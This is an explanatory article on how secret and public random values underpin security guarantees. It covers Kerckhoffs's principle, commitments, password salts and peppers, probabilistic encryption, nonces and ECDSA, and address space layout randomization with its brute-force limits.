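# Secret Randomness and Public Randomness as Sources of Security Guarantees

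## What the attacker may know, and when

Many security mechanisms use random numbers in one of two ways. The number can be a secret, like an encryption key, which protects a message only while nobody but the correspondents knows it. A random number can also keep an opponent from planning effectively without being much of a secret. A tax office that audits randomly chosen returns can publish the rules of its lottery beforehand, and the names it drew once filing has closed, without changing the odds that a would-be cheat faced. The random positions at which an operating system loads a program into memory work like the key. Some proof protocols, and some image classifiers that add random noise to their inputs, work more like the audit.

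The *distribution* specifies how likely each random value is, and the *sampled value* is the result of one draw. For a fair die, the distribution gives each face a probability of one in six, and a roll of four is a sampled value. Attackers can usually read the distribution in the source code or the manual, so security analysis assumes they know it.

*Bits of entropy* measure how unpredictable a sampled value is. A uniform choice among 2^n values has n bits, and a single guess has a 1 in 2^n chance of being right. If the value stays fixed and the attacker gets q different guesses, the chance rises to q in 2^n. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, or just under 20 bits, so a hundred guesses find it one time in ten thousand. Against a 128-bit key, even 2^60 guesses have only a 1 in 2^68 chance of success. These figures hold only for uniform choices, and people do not choose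 passwords uniformly. If one user in a hundred picks the same password, an attacker who tries it first against a stranger's account succeeds one time in a hundred. That is equivalent to less than 7 bits, however long the password is.

Computers often use a pseudorandom generator to compute a long output from a short random starting value, called a *seed*. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the US standards institute's login rules, describes small devices that compute a new login code at each use from an embedded secret seed and a clock or counter. The code may have 20 bits, but the seed must have at least 112 bits of strength, because anyone who copies it can compute every later code.

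### The system and the key

The custom of assuming that the attacker knows nearly everything comes from military telegraphy. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army's commanders could use among themselves indefinitely. The second, which became famous, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. By secrecy he meant that of the system's material part (tables, codebooks, machines), not of the key. He was concerned about capture much more than treachery, because if too many men carry the codebook, the enemy may capture it in any engagement in which one of them takes part.

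*Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) states in modern wording that the security of a cryptosystem must lie only in the choice of its keys, and that everything else should be considered public knowledge. Claude Shannon put it more briefly in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949): "the enemy knows the system". Both versions require designers to assume that the enemy has the design, but not to publish it.

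Kerckhoffs's third requirement adds that the correspondents must be able to change the key at will. Readers often forget this clause, according to *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, the introduction to an English reprint. Petitcolas generalizes from the two requirements that a system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace, because any secret is a place where the system can break.

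A *leak* is any channel through which the attacker learns all or part of a sampled value without guessing it. Kerckhoffs recounts that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lérida. Partial leaks also help the attacker. If three digits of a six-digit code leak, only a thousand candidates remain for the rest. An *adaptive attacker*, one who knows the defence and chooses each move after seeing the results of earlier ones, can often combine partial leaks to learn the whole value. For example, opening a six-digit combination lock can take up to a million tries if the attacker learns only whether each try opened it, but sixty are enough if the lock clicks at each correct digit.

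### Two questions

Kerckhoffs's line between system and key does not sort random defences by itself. An attacker on memory randomization knows the distribution, since the operating system's code fixes the range of possible positions. An attacker on a noise-adding classifier knows the distribution as well. Two further questions separate the cases:

- Must the sampled value stay hidden from the attacker, and if so, until when?
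- Does a proof limit the success of every attacker who knows everything except the sampled value?

A *secret-value guarantee* is protection that ends once the attacker learns the sampled value. A *public-distribution guarantee* is a bound on the success of every attacker who knows the code and the distribution. Usually, the bound is that any move the attacker makes succeeds with probability at most some small ε over the random draw. The draw may still have to be fresh and independent of the attacker's move. If the attacker already knows the sampled value, that value is fixed, and the probability over the draw no longer limits the attacker's success.

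Both labels can apply to the same system. For a good cipher with a random key, knowing the cipher and the key's distribution gives an attacker almost no help, but knowing the key lets the attacker decrypt everything. In practice, the cases differ in how long a sampled value stays in use. A memory offset stays in use after an attacker learns it, so the attacker can exploit it in every later step. When a classifier draws new noise for each input, learning the last draw doesn't help an attacker predict the next one.

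Not every guarantee covers "every attacker". The bound of q in 2^n for blind guessing comes from counting and holds against unlimited computing power. The bounds behind most ciphers in daily use cover only attackers with limited computing power, and they assume that some mathematical problem is hard. That assumption can fail even if the key has been kept secret. In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

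Randomness does not by itself guarantee a security bound. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2020) studies image classifiers that randomly scramble their input in the hope of being harder to fool. It defines their security through a game with fixed rules, as cryptographers do. The attacker receives a set of ordinary images, a limit on how far it may alter each one, and as much of the classifier's code as the scenario allows. It may query the classifier before submitting altered images, at most one for each original. The classifier labels each submission using fresh randomness, and the attacker's score is the share that fools it.

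A *white-box attacker* in this game knows the network's weights and the defence's code, but not the random draws still to come. Careful randomization helped against attackers who knew less. White-box attacks defeated all three defences that Sharad and colleagues tried, although more randomness made the attacks more laborious. Even if these attacks had failed, that would not have proved a limit on what other attacks could achieve.

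### Four degrees of disclosure

Security guarantees range from those that require a random value to stay secret forever from everyone but its holder to those that hold even if the attacker reads the value before doing anything.

**Hidden for the system's lifetime.** Cipher keys are the standard case, and memory offsets must also stay hidden for as long as the program runs. Keys often have to stay secret even after the system is retired, because an eavesdropper can store a message today and read it whenever the key leaks. Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries held that orders in the field need secrecy for only three or four hours, so a cipher that resists that long is enough, especially since the correspondents can change the key when they like. Kerckhoffs replied that a besieged commander's report to the relieving army may stay sensitive well beyond the day he sends it, and that an enemy who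 has solved one dispatch can instantly read any other in the same key. He thought the ability to change keys at will was essential, but also a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on through a long campaign. After a key leaks, nothing protects the messages encrypted under it, but the system can still be used with a new key.

**Some random values must be fresh and stay hidden until the attacker has acted.** Login codes that a website sends to a phone are an example. NIST requires at least six random digits, and the website may accept each code only once and only within ten minutes. The website must also limit failed attempts, because a code this short can be guessed. Sending a new code must not reset the count, because a hundred guesses spread over a hundred codes are almost as likely to succeed as a hundred guesses at one code. A thief who sees a code before it is used or expires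 can log in once, but the code is useless by the next day. Noise added to a classifier's inputs is another example, since it has to be unknown only while the attacker is choosing the input.

**Published after a commitment.** Here one side publishes the random value on purpose, and the defence depends on the other side having fixed its move first. Suppose Alice and Bob want to settle a dispute by tossing a coin over the telephone. If Alice calls first, Bob can lie about the result. If Bob announces the result first, Alice can claim she had called it correctly. A *commitment* is a message that fixes a choice, often without revealing it yet, like a sealed envelope left with the other side. Alice sends a commitment to her call, Bob tosses the coin and announces the result, and Alice then reveals her call. Bob's toss is a *public coin*, a random value that everyone sees as soon as it is generated.

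The envelope can be a *hash function*, a procedure that turns any text into a short fingerprint. The fingerprint is easy to compute, but it should be infeasible to find a text that fits a given fingerprint, or two texts that share one. If Alice hashed only the word "heads", Bob could hash both possible calls and see which one matched. She therefore puts a long random string in front of the word, sends Bob the hash of the whole, and later reveals the string and the word so that he can recompute it. A 128-bit string has too many possible values for Bob to try them all.

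No commitment scheme can both hide the choice perfectly and fix it perfectly. If only one choice is consistent with the commitment, someone with unlimited computing power can find it by trying them all. If Alice learns the toss before she commits, she wins every time, but learning it afterward doesn't help her. Proof systems that issue random challenges after a commitment depend on the same order.

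A random value can still provide security if it is published before the attacker chooses anything, but this requires a stronger proof. If the value is drawn after the attacker has chosen a move, it is enough to show that each move has a small chance of succeeding. If the value is published first, the proof must show that there is only a small chance that *any* successful move exists, because an attacker with enough time will find one if it does.

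In 1991 the cryptographer Moni Naor published a scheme that lets Alice commit to one bit. Bob first draws a random string V of 3n bits and sends it to her openly. Alice draws a secret seed of n bits, which a pseudorandom generator G stretches to 3n bits. To commit to a one, she sends G's output unchanged. To commit to a zero, she flips each bit of the output where V has a one and sends the result. Later she reveals her seed, and Bob checks which of the two strings she sent.

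Alice can cheat only if two seeds Y and Y′ exist for which G(Y), combined in this way with V, equals G(Y′). Each pair of seeds makes that true for exactly one value of V. The 2^n possible seeds form 2^(2n) pairs, and V has 2^(3n) possible values, so at most one V in 2^n allows cheating. This bound holds even if Alice has unlimited computing power and time to study V, so V need not be secret. It does have to be drawn honestly, because if Alice could choose V, she would pick one that lets her cheat. Her own seed must stay secret until she opens the commitment, or Bob could read her bit early.

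### Salt and pepper

Password storage also puts a public random value next to a secret one. A well-run website stores only a hash of each password, and at login it hashes what the user types and compares the two hashes. A thief who copies the database cannot reverse the hashes, but he can hash a list of likely passwords and look for matches. One pass through the list tests every account at once.

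A *salt* is a random string, ideally different for every user, that the server mixes with the password before hashing and stores beside the result. A thief who steals the hashes gets the salts too, but he has to hash each guess again for every different salt. Whited (2026), in *Best practices for SASL password hashing and storage*, a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, suggests a hash slow enough to add about a quarter of a second to a login. At that speed, one machine needs about three days to hash a list of a million passwords. Without salts, the thief can check the results against every account. If there are ten thousand accounts, each with its own salt, the same search takes about 79 years of machine time. He can still crack any single account whose password is on the list within three days, so a salt does little to protect a user he has singled out.

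A salt works by differing from one user to the next, so its length matters for collisions and hardly at all for guessing. NIST asks for at least 32 bits, and Whited asks for 128. With 32-bit salts, a site with about 77,000 users has an even chance that two of them share a salt. Timing matters a little, because a thief who cannot see the salts before the break-in cannot compute hashes in advance. A login protocol that sends the salt to anyone who starts to log in gives up this protection but keeps the salt's other benefits.

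A *pepper* is a random string that the server also mixes in but keeps secret, and one pepper can serve for all passwords. NIST recommends an extra step of this kind, with the key stored separately, preferably in protected hardware, and considers brute-force attacks on the stolen hashes impractical as long as the key stays secret. A pepper helps because most password leaks are database leaks, as Valsorda points out in *Salt & Pepper, please*, and a thief who gets in through the database may never reach the place where the pepper is stored.

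Even so, the pepper can end up in the password database, which must not contain it. Valsorda's sample code joins the pepper to the salt before hashing, a practice Whited advises against because a salt is not secret and may appear in the final output. The sample stores only the plain salt and the hash, but with a hashing library that writes its salt into the result, joining the two would store the pepper along with the hash.

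If the pepper leaks together with the database, the thief again faces only the salted hashes, at three days per account. Whited therefore wants peppers to be replaceable, for instance by keeping several and using the newest for each new or reset password. Replacing the pepper does not protect a database that the thief has already copied along with the old pepper. The remaining protection is the slowness of the hash and the entropy of the users' passwords.

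## Probabilistic encryption: the secret key and the random coins

In public-key encryption, Bob publishes an encryption key that anyone can use to write to him, and keeps the matching decryption key secret. An eavesdropper, Eve, has the encryption key too, which is a problem when Alice has only a few plausible messages to send. Suppose the scheme is *deterministic*, meaning that the same message under the same key always gives the same ciphertext. If Alice sends either a 0 or a 1, Eve can encrypt both and see which result matches Alice's ciphertext, as *Probabilistic Encryption using the Goldwasser–Micali (GM) method* (2018) explains. If Alice sends a six-digit login code, Eve needs at most a million encryptions, which a laptop can do in about a minute.

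A thief attacks unsalted password hashes in the same way. The attack doesn't involve Bob's decryption key, so a longer key doesn't help. Alice can prevent it by mixing fresh random numbers, her *coins*, into every encryption. The same message then has an enormous number of possible ciphertexts, so even if Eve encrypts the right guess with her own coins, her ciphertext will almost certainly differ from Alice's. The coins need plenty of entropy, or Eve can try every guess with every possible value of the coins. This is one reason faulty or rigged random number generators are dangerous.

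### What a ciphertext may reveal

Early public-key schemes relied on *trapdoor functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. Goldwasser and Micali's *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984) raised two objections to them. A function may be hard to reverse for random numbers but easy for English sentences. It may also reveal part of a message even when recovering the whole message is hard. Every deterministic scheme leaks something, because the ciphertext depends only on the message and the public key. Whether the ciphertext is even, for example, is a fact about the message that anyone can read off. Goldwasser and Micali were interested in playing poker over the telephone, where leaking the color of one card ruins the game. Richard Lipton had already found that an earlier scheme for this leaked one bit per card.

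They proposed a stricter standard, *semantic security*, under which Eve can't efficiently work out anything about the message from the ciphertext that she couldn't have worked out without it. Suppose a clinic emails test results, 90% of them negative. Eve is right 90% of the time if she always guesses "negative", and no encryption can prevent that. A semantically secure scheme ensures that intercepting the email doesn't noticeably improve her odds.

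Goldwasser and Micali made this precise by comparing two games. In the first, a referee draws a message m from a known distribution, and Eve has to guess f(m) without seeing any ciphertext. Her best strategy is to guess the most likely value, which is right with probability p. In the second, she sees the public key, chooses f herself, and gets an encryption of m before she guesses. Here f(m) can be the whole message, its first bit or any other function of it, even an uncomputable one. Let k measure the length of the key. The scheme is semantically secure if, for all polynomials P and Q, Eve needs a circuit whose size grows faster than any polynomial in k to beat p by 1/Q(k) on even a fraction 1/P(k) of the keys. She can still gain a tiny advantage, or a large one with an infeasible amount of computation.

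Cryptographers usually work with an equivalent definition, the *indistinguishability game*. Eve sees the public key and picks two messages of equal length. The referee tosses a fair coin to choose one, encrypts it and hands her the ciphertext, and she guesses which message it contains. Her *advantage* is the probability that she answers "the first" when it was the first, minus the probability that she answers "the first" when it was the second. Her chance of winning is one half plus half her advantage, so winning 51% of the time means an advantage of 0.02. A scheme is secure if every attacker with polynomially bounded resources has an advantage that shrinks faster than 1/P(k) for every polynomial P. Against deterministic encryption her advantage is 1, because she can encrypt both messages herself and compare the results with the ciphertext.

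The messages must have equal length because encryption usually doesn't hide length. If a sender encrypts "yes" or "no" letter by letter without padding, the ciphertext's length reveals which word it was, no matter how random the coins are.

Goldwasser and Micali proved that a scheme that passes the indistinguishability test is semantically secure. Suppose Eve can guess f(m) with probability greater than p. If her guesses had the same distribution for every encrypted message, they would be independent of m, and she could do no better than always guessing the most likely value. The distribution must therefore differ between some pairs of messages. Such pairs are common enough that she can find one quickly by random sampling and use it to win the indistinguishability game.

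The converse is simpler. If Eve can tell two messages apart, let the referee draw one of those two with equal probability, and she will name the right one noticeably more than half the time. (This assumes that she may choose the message distribution after seeing the public key, as modern definitions allow.)

### Squares that only Bob can recognize

Goldwasser and Micali's scheme for meeting their standard encrypts one bit at a time. It uses *quadratic residues*, the remainders that perfect squares leave after division by some number n. For example, 10² = 100 leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77, so 23 is a quadratic residue modulo 77. Anyone can make a residue by squaring a number, and anyone who knows the prime factors of n can easily recognize one. A test called the Jacobi symbol, which is easy to compute without the factors, rules out half of all candidates. Half of those that pass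 are residues, but nobody has published an efficient way to tell which ones without the factors when n is the product of two large primes.

Bob publishes n and a number y that passes the preliminary test but is not a residue, and keeps the prime factors of n secret. To send a 0, Alice draws a random x and sends x² modulo n. To send a 1, she sends y·x² modulo n, which is never a residue. With n = 77 and y = 6, if Alice draws x = 10, she sends 23 for a 0 and 61 for a 1. If she draws x = 13, she sends 15 for a 0 and 13 for a 1. Bob knows that 77 is 7 times 11, so he checks whether the number he received is a square modulo both. If Eve learns Alice's x, she can square it and see which bit Alice sent, but she learns nothing about the factors of n.

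The security proof shows that if recognizing residues is hard, Eve cannot succeed, because any successful Eve could be used to recognize them. Suppose she can distinguish two 1,000-bit messages with an advantage of 0.1. If we change one message into the other a bit at a time, her behavior shifts by 0.1 in total over at most 1,000 steps, so it shifts by at least 0.0001 at some step. If we then replace the ciphertext of the bit changed at that step with an unknown number, her answer reveals whether the number is a residue slightly more often than chance.

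By the same argument, if her advantage against one encrypted message is at most ε, her advantage against q encrypted messages is at most qε, provided that Alice uses fresh coins for each message.

The scheme's ciphertexts are too large for everyday use. With a 2,048-bit n, each message bit becomes 2,048 bits of ciphertext, so a one-kilobyte message takes up two megabytes once encrypted.

### ElGamal in small numbers

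Taher Elgamal published a more compact scheme in 1985. In the following example all arithmetic is modulo 23: after each multiplication, keep only the remainder after division by 23. Everyone knows the modulus, p = 23, and the base, g = 5. Bob draws the secret key 6 and publishes 5⁶ = 8. To encrypt a message m, Alice draws a coin k and sends two numbers, 5^k and m·8^k. The factor 8^k masks the message. For the message 10, two different coins give:

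| Coin k | First number, 5^k | Mask, 8^k | Second number, 10 × mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 14 |
| 7 | 17 | 12 | 5 |

Alice sends (10, 14) in one case and (17, 5) in the other. Bob never learns the coin k, but he can compute the mask by raising the first number to the power of his secret key, 6, because (5^k)⁶ = (5⁶)^k. For the first ciphertext, the mask is 10⁶ = 6 modulo 23. Dividing by 6 modulo 23 means multiplying by 4, since 6 × 4 = 24 leaves remainder 1, and 14 × 4 = 56 leaves remainder 10, which is the message.

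Eve can do the same if she learns the coin. Knowing that k was 3, she computes 8³ = 6 from Bob's public key, divides 14 by 6 and recovers the message 10. She doesn't need the secret key, and she learns nothing about it, because she could already make as many matching coins and ciphertexts as she liked by encrypting messages to Bob, as anyone can. With numbers of realistic size, the coin 3 doesn't help her decrypt the ciphertext that Alice made with coin 7.

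If Alice uses a coin twice, Eve can compute one message from the other. Suppose Alice reuses coin 3 to encrypt the message 3 and sends (10, 18). Eve can see the reuse because the first number repeats. If she knows or guesses that the earlier message was 10, she divides 14 by 10 to get the mask, 6, and then divides 18 by 6 to get 3. A leak of Bob's secret key is far worse, because Eve can then decrypt every ciphertext she has recorded for him.

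The example has a flaw that would remain even if its numbers were thousands of bits long. Half of the numbers from 1 to 22 are squares modulo 23. Bob's public key is one of them (8 = 10²), so every mask 8^k is a square too, and the second number Alice sends is a square exactly when her message is. Eve can test that number by raising it to the 11th power modulo 23, which gives 1 for squares and 22 for all others. Both 14 and 5 give 22, so she knows that the message is one of the eleven non-squares. In the indistinguishability game she could submit 9 and 10 and win every time. A public key that isn't a square wouldn't help, because the first number Alice sends would show whether the coin was even, and so whether the mask is a square. Goldwasser and Micali had already pointed out that this test reveals the last bit of an exponent that is otherwise hard to find.

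The test works because the powers of 5 repeat after 22 steps and 22 is divisible by 2. Other small factors would allow similar tests and would also expose part of Bob's secret key. Real systems therefore work in a *prime-order subgroup*, a set of numbers closed under multiplication whose size is a large prime. In the example, this could be the eleven squares, which are all powers of 2. Since 11 is prime, the set has no smaller subgroup (apart from the number 1 alone) for Eve to test against. Messages must also be in the set, so Alice could send 10 as 23 − 10 = 13, which is a square.

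Moving to a subgroup doesn't stop tampering. If Eve intercepts (10, 14) and doubles the second number, Bob receives (10, 5) and decrypts it to 20. Goldwasser and Micali's attacker only listens, so their definition doesn't cover an attacker who alters ciphertexts and watches how Bob reacts. Deployed systems add a check that rejects altered ciphertexts.

### Keys, coins, vectors and nonces

Encryption software draws several kinds of random values, and the rules for them differ a good deal:

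| Value | Must it stay secret? | What else must hold | What a failure exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decryption key | Yes, as long as any message under it matters | Too much entropy to guess | All messages under the key |
| Public-key encryption coins | Yes, as long as that message matters | Fresh for each message | That message |
| CBC initialization vector | No, it travels with the message | Nobody can predict it beforehand | Guesses at earlier messages become testable |
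| Counter-mode nonce | No | Never repeats under one key | The messages that share it |
| ECDSA signing nonce | Yes, as long as the key is in use | Fresh and evenly distributed | The signing key |

A leaked coin exposes its message even decades later, so the coin needs to stay secret as long as the message does. Bob doesn't need the coin to decrypt, so Alice's software can protect it by erasing it right after encryption. Bob's key is harder to protect because he has to store it and keep using it.

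CBC and counter mode are ways of using a *block cipher*, which scrambles short blocks of data, usually 128 bits, under a key that sender and receiver share. In CBC (cipher block chaining), the sender combines each block with the previous ciphertext block by exclusive or before encrypting it. Exclusive or, written ⊕, gives a 1 wherever two bit strings differ, and applying it twice with the same string restores the original. The first block has no predecessor, so the sender combines it with a random *initialization vector* and sends the vector openly.

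Suppose Eve can predict the next vector, w. She has recorded an earlier ciphertext block E(v ⊕ m), where v was the vector and m the message, and she suspects that m was u. She gets the sender to encrypt the block w ⊕ v ⊕ u, for instance through a web page that makes the victim's browser send data she has chosen. The browser XORs this block with w, which cancels the w already in it, and the encrypted result is E(v ⊕ u). This matches the earlier block exactly when her guess was right, so Eve can again test guesses by encrypting them and comparing, even without the key. In 2011 Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo used such an attack, called BEAST, to recover login cookies from connections protected by TLS 1.0, a version of the web's encryption protocol that reused the last ciphertext block as the next vector. The attack fails if the sender draws w only after Eve has supplied her block, and showing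 her w afterward does no harm.

Counter mode needs a *nonce* (a number used once) for each message, but the nonce can be predictable. The sender encrypts the nonce followed by 0, 1, 2 and so on, and combines the resulting stream with the message by exclusive or. Without the key, Eve can't compute the stream even if she chose the nonce herself. But two messages with the same nonce are encrypted with the same stream. Combining their ciphertexts cancels the stream and leaves m₁ ⊕ m₂, so anyone who knows one message can read the other.

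A counter with no entropy meets the requirement and is often safer than a random draw. Random 96-bit nonces have about one chance in 2^33 of repeating within 2^32 messages, whereas a counter repeats only if something resets it, as happens when an administrator restores a server from an old copy.

A nonce has a much more dangerous job in ECDSA, a widely used scheme for digital signatures, the codes that prove who issued a message (some watermarks for AI-generated text use signatures too). The signer holds a secret key d and draws a secret nonce k for each message. The signature consists of a number r, which depends only on k and public values, and a number s = (z + r·d)/k, where z is a hash of the message and all arithmetic is modulo a public prime. Everyone can see r, s and z. If k leaks, one line of algebra gives the key:

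d = (s·k − z)/r.

Leaking an ElGamal coin exposes only one message, because Alice computes the ciphertext from her message, public information and the coin, without Bob's secret key. An ECDSA signer uses the long-term key to compute every signature, and only the random number k hides it. An attacker who learns k for one signature can therefore recover the key and sign anything in the victim's name.

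Reusing k exposes the signing key, just as leaking k does. Two signatures made with the same k have the same r, and then k = (z₁ − z₂)/(s₁ − s₂). In 2010 a group of hackers showed that Sony had signed PlayStation 3 software with the same k every time, and recovered the signing key. A small bias in k can also expose the key. In 2024 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum found that the remote-login program PuTTY, with one type of key, used 521-bit values of k whose first nine bits were always zero, and that about 60 signatures were enough to compute the key. Many systems now calculate k from the secret key and the message with a specified hash procedure, so they don't need to draw it at random, but k must still stay secret.

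Probabilistic encryption is therefore only partly an example of a public-distribution guarantee. Even if Eve knows the program and the exact distribution of keys and coins, the proof limits the advantage of every attacker with bounded computing power. But that limit is an average over values she hasn't seen, and it no longer holds for a message once she learns its coin, however late. The vector in CBC is closer to the public kind, since Eve may see it as long as she doesn't see it too early, but the block cipher's key must remain secret throughout.

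### What the proofs assume

Even when a message's coins stay secret, the security proofs depend on unproven assumptions. A one-time pad, which uses a random key as long as the message and never reuses it, hides the message even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. Public-key encryption can't do this, because such an attacker can search for a secret key that matches Bob's public key. Goldwasser and Micali proved that anyone who breaks their scheme can also recognize quadratic residues efficiently, and assumed that nobody can. ElGamal in a prime-order subgroup depends on a similar assumption, that no efficient method can distinguish g^(ab) from a random element of the subgroup when given g^a and g^b for random a and b.

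If an assumption of this kind fails, good randomness does not protect the encryption. The first number of every ElGamal ciphertext is 5^k, where k is Alice's coin, and Bob's public key is computed from his secret key in the same way. Anyone who can efficiently undo this exponentiation can compute every coin and every secret key from public data, including any new keys of the same type.

AI systems challenged several such assumptions in late 2026. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, made it easier to forge signatures under 1,024-bit RSA keys and to factor the keys themselves (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). RSA, an older public-key system than Goldwasser and Micali's, also relies on a number whose factors only Bob knows. Keys of 1,024 bits were already obsolete, and those of 2,048 bits or more remain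 secure against the new methods.

On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several *post-quantum* standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices. Its running time grows much more slowly with problem size than cryptographers had thought possible. ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, a standard for signatures, use this kind of structure.

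This does not break either standard. The Cryptography Incident Review Group calculated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that attacking even the smallest versions this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks. The speedup appears as the lattice's degree, one of its dimensions, grows, but both standards fix the degree at 256. Ryan (2026) noted in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that Anthropic's own paper also calls the attack impractical at the standards' sizes.

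Anthropic told the Cryptography Incident Review Group that it had found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The group regards this as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure, but it expects improvements to the new attack soon and wants standards based on more varied mathematics. It also mentions separate attacks by ordinary computers on structured lattices, which build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem takes exponential time to solve. Many researchers had considered the conjecture safe for years, which is a reason for some humility about the assumptions that remain.

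The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged on 5 December are a separate matter from the lattice papers, and probably more serious for systems now in use. According to the two companies, the flaws have always existed, so keys of the affected types were never as strong as their owners believed. Neither company has named an algorithm or published its methods. In a post reproduced in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who says he was briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected, which would include ECDSA. His advice is the most specific public hint, but it isn't a technical finding. Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) notes that the statement NIST issued on 3 December (NIST, 2026) names no algorithms either.

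Anthropic and OpenAI seem to take the problem seriously. They had planned to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and to move critical systems sooner. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies, including these two, urged everyone else to speed up too.

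In an advisory that Tsai quotes, the US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they can. Switching to encryption based on new mathematics will not protect the data they have already collected.

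## Randomized memory addresses and memory tags

A cryptographic key can have 128 bits or more, and a program needs it in only a few places. Operating systems also protect programs with much smaller secrets, such as the random positions of code and data in memory. These positions are hard to keep secret because a running program constantly uses its own addresses and leaves copies of them throughout its memory.

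These attacks exploit *memory corruption*. C and C++, the languages of most operating systems and browsers, let a program write to memory without checking that the write stays within bounds. Suppose a web server reserves 64 bytes for a line of text and copies in whatever a visitor sends. If the visitor sends 100 bytes, the last 36 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. That often includes the *return address*, the location where the program continues when the current function finishes. An attacker who overwrites it in such a *buffer overflow* controls what the program does next. Another common flaw, *use-after-free*, arises when a program releases a block of memory but keeps using an old *pointer* (a stored address) to it. If the block now holds the attacker's data, the program treats that data as its own.

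Attackers once put machine code into the text they sent and aimed the return address at it. The W^X rule now prevents this by allowing a page of memory to be writable or executable, but not both. Attackers therefore reuse code the program has already loaded. Almost every Unix program loads the standard C library, libc, and attackers can call a libc function that runs any command it receives as text. *Return-oriented programming*, which is more flexible, strings together short fragments of existing code. The attacker has to know where the code is for either method to work.

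*Address space layout randomization* (ASLR) hides memory addresses from attackers. When a program starts, the operating system shifts whole regions of its memory by random offsets. The flaw is still there, but an attacker who aims at the wrong address usually just crashes the program. *HAVE* (Sammartino and Pasquini, 2026) describes an overflow with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 that is nearly harmless in a program with ASLR and related protections, but trivial to exploit without them. ASLR doesn't protect against flaws that don't involve addresses. If a program passes a visitor's text to the operating system as a command, the attack works equally well with every memory protection switched on.

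### Sixteen bits

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, measured how long it takes to guess a small offset. They attacked PaX, a set of Linux patches that included ASLR, on a 32-bit machine. Of the 32 bits in an address, the lowest 12 give a position within a page of memory, so PaX couldn't randomize them without misaligning the pages. It kept the top 4 fixed to leave room for large blocks of memory. That leaves 16 bits to randomize for the region that contains libc, and one offset shifts the entire region.

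The target was the Apache web server. Apache had no known overflow at the time, so the researchers added one, modeled on a real vulnerability in an Oracle module. Apache answers visitors through child processes, which are copies of a parent process and inherit its memory layout. When a child crashes, the parent makes another with the same layout, so the offset stays the same while the attacker keeps guessing.

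The attacker also needs to know whether a guess was right. For each possible offset, Shacham and colleagues computed where libc's "sleep" function would be and set the return address to that location. A wrong guess crashed the child process and closed the connection at once, while the right one made the connection hang for 16 seconds. Once they knew the offset, they could compute the address of every other function in libc, and a second overflow made the server run a command of their choice.

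There are 2^16 = 65,536 possible offsets, so an attacker who tries them in order needs about 32,768 probes on average. At roughly 200 bytes per probe, that is 6.4 megabytes of network traffic. In ten trials, the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds and averaged 216, or about 150 probes a second. Drawing a new layout for every probe would only have doubled the expected number of probes.

Brad Spengler, whose grsecurity project distributed PaX, objected that the test conditions unrealistically favored the attacker. The mailing-list post *Re: Re: On the Effectiveness of Address Space Randomization* (Eren, 2004) quotes his complaints in full. The attack apparently ran over a local network, where connections are about a hundred times faster than over the internet, and Apache accepted 150 connections at once. The attack also relied on a pointer that Apache happened to leave on the *stack*, the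 area for short-lived data. Without it, the attacker would have had to guess the stack's 24-bit offset too.

The speed complaint is fair, but even a hundredfold slowdown would only stretch the average attack to six hours, which isn't much protection for an unmonitored server. The missing pointer matters more. Without it, guessing the two offsets one after the other is a 25-bit problem by Shacham and colleagues' count, or about 31 hours at their speed, and guessing both at once is a 40-bit problem.

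Spengler's best argument was that a program watching for crashes would notice a brute-force attack within five attempts. If the server then shuts down, the attacker's chance is 5 in 65,536, or about 1 in 13,000. Shacham and colleagues had considered such watchers and rejected them, because anyone who can crash the server a few times could then take it offline. They cited an estimate that Amazon lost $180,000 per hour of downtime. Blocking only the attacker's machine fails if the attacker controls thousands of machines and uses each once. Spengler replied by asking whether an hour of downtime costs more than 100,000 stolen credit card numbers, and for many sites it surely doesn't. As with a six-digit login code, the protection depends mostly on how many guesses the defender allows.

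The researchers advised moving to 64-bit machines, which they expected to have at least 40 bits available for randomization. At 150 guesses a second, finding a 40-bit offset takes about 115 years on average. Real systems have used fewer bits. *Hacking Blind*, by Bittau, Belay and colleagues, gives a figure of 28 for 64-bit Linux. The same attack would find a 28-bit offset in about ten days on average, but only if the administrator overlooked more than a hundred million crashes.

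### One pointer is enough

A leaked address makes these calculations irrelevant. ASLR shifts a region as a block, so the distances inside it stay the same, and anyone with a copy of the library can look them up. Suppose one function is 5,000 bytes from the start of a library and another is 12,000. If an attacker learns that the first is at address 40,965,000, the library starts at 40,960,000 and the second function is at 40,972,000. This works whether the offset had 16 bits of entropy or 40. Iravani, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *LIPPEN*, a proposal for encrypting pointers, write that the protection "collapses" once the layout is disclosed.

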